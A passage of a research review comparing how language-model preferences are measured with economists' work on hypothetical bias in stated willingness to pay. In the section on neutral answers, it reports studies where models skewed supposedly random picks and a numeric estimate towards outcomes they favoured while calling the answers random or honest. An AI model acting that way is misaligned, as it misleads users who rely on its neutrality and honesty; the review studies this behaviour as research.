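#### What the null result leaves open

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the standard method does not reveal desires that motivate a model the way an animal's preferences motivate the animal. They add that rankings that look misaligned, such as those favouring some nationalities, are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their data support the first conclusion for these seven models, which did not include the strongest models available at the time.

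The second goes too far if it is meant to cover exchange rates, because a model in this experiment had nothing to give up. A translator who would rather donate £100 to a hospital than to an opera house may translate just as carefully for either, and her preference shows only when she has £100 to give. Similarly, a model whose choices imply that one life in one country is worth ten in another could write equally good essays for both countries and still use that rate to decide where to send the only ambulance.

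The last row of the table is also some evidence against the view that prizes don't matter. Models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt offered no prize, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The researchers treat harm as an outside cue, like the plea for effort, because they chose the harmful causes themselves and never fitted utilities to them. But the models would presumably have ranked those causes very low. Perhaps a strong enough aversion does make the writing worse, or perhaps safety training makes models hold back around harmful topics whatever they prefer. Fitting utilities to the harmful causes would help distinguish these explanations.

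### Advice, refusals and effort

A model's preference is more likely to show when its answer directly decides who gains. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested several kinds of behaviour in five unnamed frontier models from two companies. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 entities that a user might donate to, and turned the choices into Elo ratings. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities from most to least preferred.

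The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in all five models. These correlations are much higher than those between abstract values and dilemmas, which were below zero for two models. This is probably because preferring one named entity to another means much the same thing in a pair as in a list, whereas "privacy" may mean very different things in a question about principles and in a story about a hospital.

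The models' preferences carried over to their advice. When a user asked which of two entities to support, the ranking implied by the advice correlated with the model's own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Models also refused more often to give advice about entities they preferred less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

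These results are strong, but the behaviour tested is very close to the measure. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and the second prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences. The correlation also doesn't show that the preference caused the advice. A model might both prefer and recommend a charity because it is effective, and a user would want a recommendation made for that reason.

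Slama and colleagues then tested whether these preferences affected performance. Models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and were told each time that a correct answer would help the user win money for one of the 72 entities. Two of the five models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One tended to be less accurate when it preferred the entity, and two showed no relationship.

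The correlation of 0.64 does not measure the size of the effect, which was small. The model that produced it was 88.9% accurate for the entities it liked least and 89.5% accurate for those it liked most, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. The researchers found no significant effect for any model on harder work (53 general assistant tasks and 16 hacking challenges), but they compared only the five most and five least preferred entities, which was too little data to detect a small effect.

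#### When the answer decides the outcome

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' preferences affected answers that were supposed to be neutral. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. In the GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models, the picks favoured the activities the model had said it preferred. The bias remained when the models had a clock they could use to make a truly random choice, and most of the models still presented their picks as random.

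In another experiment, the user had a bet that would send a donation to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the model's estimate of some quantity was above or below a threshold. Most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause to some degree. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes, and an estimate under 40 million would send the donation to the good cause. Its estimate fell in steps from 54 million to 36 million, while it repeatedly described the answer as honest in its reasoning.

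This looks like the opposite of Zhou and Ackerman's finding, since a prize tied to the answer changed the answer. The results may differ because of how the answer leads to the prize. An estimate, a random pick or a piece of advice determines the outcome directly, so the model can get the outcome it favours by shifting a number or naming a different option. An essay wins the prize only if it is better than a rival essay, so the model would have to try harder to get it.

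In an exploratory experiment that complicates this account, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. But a transfer also directly decides who gets the money, so it resembles the advice more than the essays.

### From one-shot choices to games

None of the experiments on advice, essays or estimates used an exchange rate as the predictor. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did so in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They estimated the rates at which models trade off their own earnings, equality and an environmental good, then tested whether those rates predicted how the models played games. The rates came from the models' choices in 15 sets of one-shot problems, a step the paper calls "elicitation". Most of the sets were adapted from experiments on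 people. In one, the model divides tokens between itself and a stranger. In another, it makes a series of choices between ten tokens for an environmental cause and an amount for itself that varies from choice to choice.

Write $X$ for the model's tokens, $Y$ for the other party's and $E$ for the environmental outcome. Apart from a constant scale, the value of an outcome is

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_a Y\right]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E$$

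The weight on money is $\theta_m$, and $\theta_a$ is the share of that weight placed on the other party's tokens. The weights on the gap between the two parties and on the environment are $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$. The absolute values of $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ add up to one. One environmental unit is worth $\theta_{env}/\theta_m$ tokens, so if $\theta_{env}$ is 0.6 and $\theta_m$ is 0.4, the exchange rate is 1.5 tokens per unit. The rate for equality is $\theta_{eq}/\theta_m$, the number of tokens the model would give up to narrow the gap by one token. The fit also estimates how erratically the model chooses, to separate mistakes from preferences.

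The same models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) then played three games against a scripted partner whose rule was stated in the prompt. In a public goods game, each token a player contributes earns that player less than one token but also earns something for the partner. In a collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some of their tokens unless they contribute enough together. In a common-pool resource game, both draw on a stock that can collapse. The researchers created 500 scenarios for each game and refitted the weights to the models' choices in them.

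#### How the predictions missed

In the one-shot problems, all three models valued a token for the other party about as much as one for themselves, so $\theta_a$ was close to a half, but it was close to zero in every game. The environmental weight was high in the one-shot problems and much lower in the games, especially the common-pool game, where it was almost zero. The weight on equality was near zero throughout.

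For example, in the last round of a public goods game, each token contributed might return 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, setting aside any effect on the environment. A model that weighs both players equally should contribute all ten of its tokens, which earns it 6 and its partner 8, and this is what the one-shot weights predict. A model that cares only about its own earnings should keep all ten, as the weights from the games predict.

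Abels and colleagues compared predicted and actual outcomes in the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a mismatch. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than the one-shot weights predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where their partners also got much less than predicted. Environmental outcomes were often but not always worse than predicted.

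The researchers also gave the models personas with known priorities. When the persona cared only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.945 in the one-shot problems, 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool game. If all the remaining weight went to money, one environmental unit would be worth about 17, 66, 7 and 0.7 tokens respectively. Part of that spread comes from the arithmetic, as it did for Gemini's hotel prices, but a rate of 0.7 would lead to quite different decisions from the other three.

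The one-shot problems could also understate self-interest. A persona instructed to care only about material payoffs had an average material weight of 0.984 in the games, close to the intended 1, but only 0.626 in the one-shot problems. Those problems may push models towards generous answers whatever their instructions, perhaps because many of the problems closely resemble published experiments on fairness, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

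Abels and colleagues found that weights fitted in one game predicted play in another better than a benchmark that knew the persona's intended priorities and played optimally. The benchmark scores very badly when models make mistakes, because a perfectly optimal player gives mistakes almost no probability. Comparing only the predicted actions avoids this problem, and the transferred weights usually still picked the right action at least as often as the benchmark. Weights from the collective-risk game were the best at predicting play in the other two.

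The tokens are imaginary in both the games and the one-shot problems, so the experiment shows that a rate can fail to carry over from one kind of hypothetical choice to another. It does not test real conduct.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues came closest to choices with consequences, because the 20 models in their study had to begin the task they picked. In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Models were usually more likely to choose the short version when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in models with greater general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that don't, which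 could be chance with so few models.

In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly favoured questions that the researchers had devised to fit what models write when told to write anything they like. When an honest answer to a question would be unwelcome, they chose a comparable question instead about six times out of seven (a gap of about 310 Elo points). In a third experiment, they chose between office tasks and tended to prefer scientific and technical work to real estate.

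Wang and colleagues didn't compare these choices with stated preferences, or with the same choices made without having to do the task. They argue that having to do the chosen task gives a model reason to choose truthfully, just as paying people according to their choices does in economics experiments. It is less clear whether 40 temperature conversions are any more of a burden to a model than 20. The researchers measure effort by output length and admit that this may not capture what a model finds demanding.

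They also report no exchange rates. Every trial in the first experiment offered two amounts of the same work, so the model never had to trade one kind against another. A small change would be to have the model choose between 20 temperature conversions and a varying number of metaphors, then write whatever it picked. The number of metaphors at which it chose each option equally often would give an exchange rate from enacted choices. The researchers would need to adjust for position, as they did in their own fits, because some models strongly favoured one position. Llama 3.3 70B's bias towards the first office task it saw was equivalent to 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1 between otherwise equal tasks.

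The first claim extends only partly to these enacted choices. On the hypothetical questions, more capable models were less likely to have preferences that formed cycles (a correlation of −0.67). On the office tasks, this relationship mostly disappeared once the researchers removed models with a strong tendency to choose options by their position.

### Which measure has predicted what

| Work | What the researchers predicted from | What they predicted | Result |
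|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Ackerman | Forced choices | More forced choices | 94.4% correct |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Forced choices | Free-form answers | Over 60% correct for the largest models |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Forced choices | Quality of written work | No reliable effect |
| Slama and colleagues | Forced choices | Donation advice | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.98 |
| Slama and colleagues | Forced choices | Accuracy on questions | Mixed, under 1 percentage point |
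| Betley and colleagues | Stated liking for activities | Picks meant to be random | Related in some models |
| Abels and colleagues | Exchange rates from one-shot choices | Play in games | Models earned more for themselves than predicted |
| Abels and colleagues | Exchange rates from another game | Play in games | Usually at least as good as knowing the persona |

None of these researchers asked a model to state an exchange rate and then checked it against what the model did. Slama and colleagues collected a direct ranking, but used the Elo ratings from forced choices to predict behaviour. The ranking and the ratings agreed so closely that the ranking would probably have predicted the advice about as well. Betley and colleagues used what models said about their preferences, but those answers did not include exchange rates.

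Models' stated numbers have therefore been compared with their decisions mainly in studies like the one on clinical diagnosis, where fitted costs matched more decisions than stated costs did. That comparison favoured the fitted costs from the start, and the decisions were only answers about written cases. None of these studies shows that a choice-implied rate is a better predictor of a model's behaviour than a stated rate.

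The results suggest that how well a rate predicts behaviour depends heavily on how closely the measurement resembles that behaviour. Forced choices predicted other forced choices and advice in nearly the same words, and one game predicted another better than the one-shot problems did. Anyone who wants to know how a model will trade delay against privacy in a hospital's records system should probably measure the rate on decisions from that system. A rate taken from a general questionnaire could be wrong by a large factor, whether the model stated it or a researcher fitted it.

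## What people say they would pay and what they pay

Economists have the same worry about people, whose answers to a questionnaire may not match what they do in a shop or at the ballot box. Economists can test this by asking someone what a thing is worth to them and then offering to sell it to them for real money, which researchers working on language models mostly can't do. More than a hundred such studies show that people usually say they would pay more than they do. The size of the gap depends on the good and on the question. Asking people to choose between options, instead of asking them for a price, doesn't reliably close it.

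### Pricing what nobody sells

When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, fishermen could calculate their losses from the smaller catch and its market price. Many people who would never see that coast also minded the damage, but no market price reflected how much. Economists estimate such values by contingent valuation. They describe a programme that would prevent another spill and ask people what they would pay for it. The answers give a stated exchange rate between money and the environment.

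A 1990 US law made polluters pay for damage of this kind. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to decide whether the surveys were good enough to use, so it appointed a panel of experts. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) lists several reasons for doubt. In one survey, people offered as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. The average offer per bird was therefore 100 times higher for the smallest group than for the largest.

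Defenders of the method blamed the wording. The survey described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", and respondents may have heard these as much the same. Critics thought people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which doesn't grow with the number of birds. Under either explanation, dividing the dollars by the number of birds doesn't give an exchange rate.

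The panel also doubted that respondents kept their budgets in mind. A household might sincerely offer $50 to prevent one oil spill, but there are many other spills to prevent, and many polluted rivers and smoggy valleys to clean up. If it offered $50 for each of 200 such programmes, it would owe $10,000.

### How large is the gap?

The gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called hypothetical bias. Researchers usually report it as a ratio, so someone who says they would pay $15 but pays $10 has a ratio of 1.5.

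One early test the panel reviewed asked people for contributions to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawned. Some requests were hypothetical and others were real. Many more people agreed to the hypothetical request, but those who agreed offered similar amounts in both groups. Most of the bias came from people who said they would give something but would have given nothing.

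In 2001 List and Gallet combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. One of their main conclusions was that the bias is larger when people name the price at which they would sell something than when they name the price they would pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) reanalyzed their data and found that this conclusion depended on two extreme values from a single study, which had used an open question for the hypothetical price and an auction for the real one.

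Murphy and colleagues then kept only studies of buying that had used the same method for both prices, which left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio was 1.35, but a few very large ratios, one of them above 25, raised the mean to 2.60. The median is the better guide to what a typical survey will find, though some surveys are far less accurate.

They also found that the bias rose with the stated amount. Their model predicts almost no bias when people say they would pay $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Some of this pattern would appear anyway, because exaggeration itself raises the stated amount.

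The largest of these analyses, *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), screened over 500 articles and used 131 studies. Stated values were about twice the real ones, according to a university news release, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). In the release, Hu notes that the "real" spending also took place in experiments, where some people knew that researchers were watching, so the true gap may be larger.

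*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) left out public goods such as clean rivers and found a much smaller bias of 21%.

| Analysis | What it covers | Stated value as a multiple of the amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 experiments | About 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 comparisons from 28 studies | 2.60 (mean), 1.35 (median) |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | About 2 |
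| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 comparisons from 77 studies, consumer goods only | 1.21 |

List and Gallet found that people overstate what they would pay by more for public goods than for private ones, and this result held up when Murphy and colleagues rechecked it. The difference distorts exchange rates between public and private goods. If people overstated everything by the same factor, only the rates between goods and money would be distorted. Suppose a woman says she would pay $10 for a cinema ticket and $10 towards a cleaner beach. If she overstates the ticket by a factor of 1.2 and the beach by a factor of 3, she would really pay $8.33 and $3.33. Her answers value the two equally, but her spending implies that the ticket is worth 2.5 times as much to her.

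### Voting instead of naming a price

The NOAA panel recommended that surveys ask people whether they would vote for a programme that would cost them a given sum, such as $40 in tax, instead of asking the most they would pay. Americans do vote on public spending in real referendums, but nobody asks them to put a price on a coastline. The panel also thought that open questions invite exaggeration, because people can name a large figure to make a point without having to pay it. A voter has no such reason to mislead, because voting against their own preference gains them nothing.

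The panel accepted that people might still answer a survey differently from how they would vote in a real ballot. They might say yes to please an interviewer who seems to care about the environment, or say no because they think the oil company should pay.

Survey researchers already knew that small changes in how attitude questions are asked affect the answers. When "don't know" is a listed option, close to a quarter of Americans choose it on most such questions, but the same people pick a side when it isn't listed. Fewer people agree to "forbid" something than to "not allow" it. The panel advised offering a "would not vote" answer alongside "for" and "against", and *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* examines that recommendation.

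Murphy and colleagues found less bias in choice-based formats, and Penn and Hu found less in choice experiments, in which people pick between options that differ in several features. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that prices inferred from people's choices among products overstated real spending by about 10 percentage points more than prices people gave directly. Marketing researchers widely believe the reverse, and one pricing textbook that Schmidt and Bijmolt quote calls the results of direct questioning "at best useless", so the finding surprised them.

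The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers sorted the formats differently. Murphy and colleagues count saying yes or no to a single price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. Yes-or-no questions could therefore do well in both analyses. The analyses would still disagree about choice experiments, which may do worse for consumer goods than for public ones. For consumer goods, the rate implied by hypothetical choices was further from what people paid than the rate they stated, which matters for anyone who assumes that choices are the truer measure.

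Yes-or-no questions also produce little information. A yes at $40 shows only that the programme is worth at least $40 to that person, so researchers need many respondents at many prices. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) warn that estimates from the single-question format can be imprecise and unreliable. Asking a follow-up question at another price helps, but it brings back the bias towards the starting figure found in the early surveys. Burone and Leitner (2025) varied the first price in a survey about the value of health and found strong evidence that it shifted the exact figure people gave afterwards.

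### Warnings, certainty and consequences

The most popular remedy is to give respondents a short warning, which economists call "cheap talk", before the questions. In a typical script, researchers tell respondents that people often say they would pay more than they actually do, perhaps because they forget their household budget, and ask them to answer as if they were in a real shop. Some scripts include figures, such as those from a study in which 80% of people said they would buy a product and 43% did.

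Crane reports that Penn and Hu found that cheap talk cut the gap between stated and real spending by 41%. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019), a later analysis of 67 studies, found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20%. The two results agree. For example, if people say they would pay $20 for something they would actually buy at $10, removing 41% of the gap lowers their answer to about $16, a drop of about 20%.

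Results vary widely around these averages. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve studies that tested a script and published its wording. Three found that the script worked, four had mixed results and five found that it didn't work. One reason may be that a script has little to correct when the bias is small, as Penn and Hu suggest.

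Many of these tests also can't show whether the script corrects answers or only lowers them, because they compare answers with and without the script and involve no real sales. If the original answers were accurate, a script that lowers them makes them less accurate. One of the twelve studies did compare hypothetical choices of mandarin oranges with real ones, and it found no bias.

Another remedy is a certainty question, which asks people who say yes how sure they are. The researcher can then count only the confident answers. Suppose 60 people in 100 say they would pay $20 but only 40 would do it. If 20 of the 60 admit to being unsure, dropping them gives the right total. Crane reports that this approach removed 99% of the gap. But the researcher has to choose the cut-off for confidence, and one chosen to match real payments will remove the bias by construction.

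#### Making the answer count

The remaining remedy is to convince people that their answers matter, which according to Crane removed 95% of the gap. The theory comes from *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2007), which analyzes how a rational person would answer a survey. In a later commentary, Carson and Groves (2010) explain that a question is "consequential" if respondents think their answer might influence a decision they care about. They then have a reason to answer carefully, as they do when they vote. If the answer can't affect anything, respondents have no reason to prefer one answer to another, so economic theory doesn't predict which they will give.

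On this view, most experiments on hypothetical bias are irrelevant. They compare real payments with answers to questions that participants know have no consequences, whereas a government survey about a new tax matters to the people who might have to pay it. Carson and Groves's best example is a water project in Rhode Island. In a survey meant to inform the decision, 48% of respondents supported the project at a cost of $250, and 46% of voters supported it in the binding referendum that followed. The two figures are close, but they come from only one case at one price.

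They also argue that the gap is not always an error in the survey. When a charity asks people whether they would give to a possible appeal, they have a reason to say yes, since this makes the appeal more likely and commits them to nothing. When the appeal comes, they have a reason to give too little and let others pay. The survey overstates the value of the cause and the donations understate it, so the true value lies in between. If people say they would give $30 each and then give $10, reporting a threefold bias attributes the whole gap to the survey.

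Cheap talk, a warning that other people said yes and then didn't pay, looks worse in this framework. People who read the warning might think that the product was disappointing or that their neighbours won't pay. Either thought could lower their answers without making them more honest.

### When behaviour is the worse guide

Economists measure hypothetical bias against real payments, but they have reasons to distrust behaviour too, as estimates of the value of a life show. They often make these estimates by comparing the wages of safe and dangerous jobs. Suppose a dangerous job pays $1,000 a year more and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Ten thousand such workers together earn an extra $10 million a year for one extra expected death, so an economist would value a life at $10 million.

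*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with inferring the value of a life from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. These jobs differ from safe ones in other ways that affect pay, and the people who take them may be less bothered by danger than most. Workers may also misjudge small risks. If they accept $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death but believe the risk is 1 in 20,000, they value a life at $20 million, while an economist would infer $10 million, even though the choice involved real money. Weak self-control and inattention can also make choices a poor guide to values, as when people who consider life priceless don't wear a seatbelt.

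To avoid these problems, Abdel Haq and colleagues asked a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of invented life stories, each a few paragraphs long. They randomly varied the income and age at death in each story to estimate how much income people would trade for a longer life. GPT-5.4 then chose between the same stories. Both the people's and the model's choices were hypothetical.

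When the model answered directly, its choices implied exchange rates similar to people's. Based on the published coefficients, it gave longevity about 45% more weight relative to income than people did, and hardship at work about 30% less, but the margins of error are wide enough that these differences could be due to chance. When the model reasoned first, it gave longevity about 130% more weight than people did, and the researchers could distinguish this rate from people's. Although reasoning moved the longevity rate further from people's, it made the model better at predicting which story a person would choose.

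### Showing an agent or telling it

People increasingly let AI agents choose for them, either by describing what they want or by showing the agent their past choices. Ellis and Huang compared the two approaches in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, an experiment with 267 Americans and real prizes. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. Afterwards they made their own choices from 13 new pairs, and the researchers checked how many of those choices the agents had predicted.

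An agent that saw the person's earlier choices predicted 74% correctly, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only the instructions and 65% for one that knew nothing about the person. The three-point gap between choices and instructions is small but unlikely to be chance. The choices improved accuracy over the 65% baseline by about 50% more than the instructions did. As few as two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy from the instructions, provided they weren't from the easy questions, where most people choose alike.

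Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A standard economic model fitted to each person's earlier choices did about as well as the better agent, at 75%. The remaining errors may come mostly from people's own inconsistency. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed people the same pair of life stories again four weeks later, and the people made the same choice only 74% of the time.

Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap comes mainly from people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. They had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices, and an agent using these instructions predicted 73% of choices correctly, which was not statistically different from its accuracy when it used the 13 choices directly. The human instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. The result shows that written instructions can convey people's preferences, but because Claude worked from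 the choices, it doesn't show that people knew those preferences themselves. Some may not have known how they choose. People who often broke the standard rules of rational choice were harder to predict from their choices and especially from their own instructions. Either difficulty describing their preferences or not knowing them would explain this.

Accuracy also depended somewhat on who wrote the instructions. GPT-5.4 got 71% right when it followed its own instructions, no better than with the human-written ones, and 74% when it followed Claude's.

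Results varied widely between people around the average. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The researchers also asked people which agent should act for them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56% picked it, which is not reliably more than half.

Ellis and Huang tested their agents on new choices, which the study of medical diagnoses did not do. Their design would suit language models too. A researcher could have a model write instructions describing its own trade-offs, then test how well a second copy predicts the first one's choices from those instructions and from a record of earlier choices.

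### What carries over to language models

Models, like people, may give the answer that others approve of. The NOAA panel worried that people would say yes to an interviewer because protecting nature sounds good. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, and for many questions about trade-offs it is easy to guess which answers people approve of, such as that lives count equally everywhere or that a missed diagnosis is very serious. This could be why the models in the diagnosis study gave a missed diagnosis more weight in their stated values than in their decisions, but it doesn't explain well why two models ranked privacy far lower in the abstract than in dilemmas.

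The panel recommended experiments to measure how much the interviewer affects the answers. A similar experiment on a model could vary who seems to be asking, for instance a hospital's ethics board or its finance department, and test whether the stated rate changes more than the rate implied by the model's choices.

There is much stronger evidence that the question's format affects the answers. Adding a neutral option changes many people's answers, and it changed GPT-4o's answers about lives in different countries. Both people and models also reverse their preferences between bets when asked to price them instead of choosing between them.

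The panel's preferred format, voting, is supposed to restrain exaggeration, but it did not work reliably with models. Claude Haiku 4.5's votes on water quality gave no upper limit, while its open answers did.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that studies of models usually have no real payment to compare with, so the gap between a stated and a choice-implied rate is more like a gap between two kinds of survey question. Economists make similar comparisons for people. Murphy and colleagues cite a large review in which survey values correlated at 0.89 with values estimated from behaviour, such as travel to a park. They treat this correlation only as a test of whether the two measures agree, because the estimates from behaviour are uncertain too.

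A model also has no budget of its own. When cheap talk works, it does so largely by reminding people that money spent on one thing is not available for another. That reminder has no obvious meaning for a model that is spending nothing, or spending a user's money. It could still matter when a model acts for a household with a known income, because the model can take the household's budget into account. It would be misleading to call a failure to do so hypothetical bias, because the mistake would be about the user's situation.

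Carson and Groves's remedy raises a similar problem. They suggest telling people that a survey will guide policy, which works because people care about the policy and believe the researcher. A researcher can tell a model that its answer will decide where an ambulance goes, but the model may suspect a test, and nobody knows whether it cares about the outcome in the way the remedy requires. If its answer changes, it may have taken the question more seriously, or it may have recognised the kind of question that calls for caution.

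A model asked for a hypothetical and a real price in separate conversations can't adjust one answer to match the other, which makes it easier to study than a person in this respect. People who give both prices may try to be consistent. Murphy and colleagues suggest this as a reason why they found less bias in studies that asked the same people for both, although Schmidt and Bijmolt found more. Asking a model at every price also takes little compute, which removes the main drawback of yes-or-no questions.

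But repeated answers from a model don't mean the same thing as answers from many people. If 40% of a thousand voters say yes to a $40 tax, the researcher learns how values differ across the population, whereas a model that says yes 40% of the time shows how inconsistent one chooser is. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that for an average pair of life stories, 20% of people truly preferred the life that the majority rejected. GPT-5.4 mostly followed the majority and repeated its choices far more reliably than people did, so asking it a thousand times would not reproduce that 20%.

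A model's answers may also come from what it has read about people. Its training text contains people's claims about what matters, descriptions of what they did, and decades of research on the gap between the two. Abdel Haq and colleagues collected the model's choices before their survey results were public, so it could not have copied the answers. They still can't tell whether it had learned what people value or only the biases in how people choose. Using cheap talk on a model would raise the same doubt. If a warning about exaggeration lowered the price it named, the model might have reconsidered the trade-off or written what a person says after hearing such a warning.
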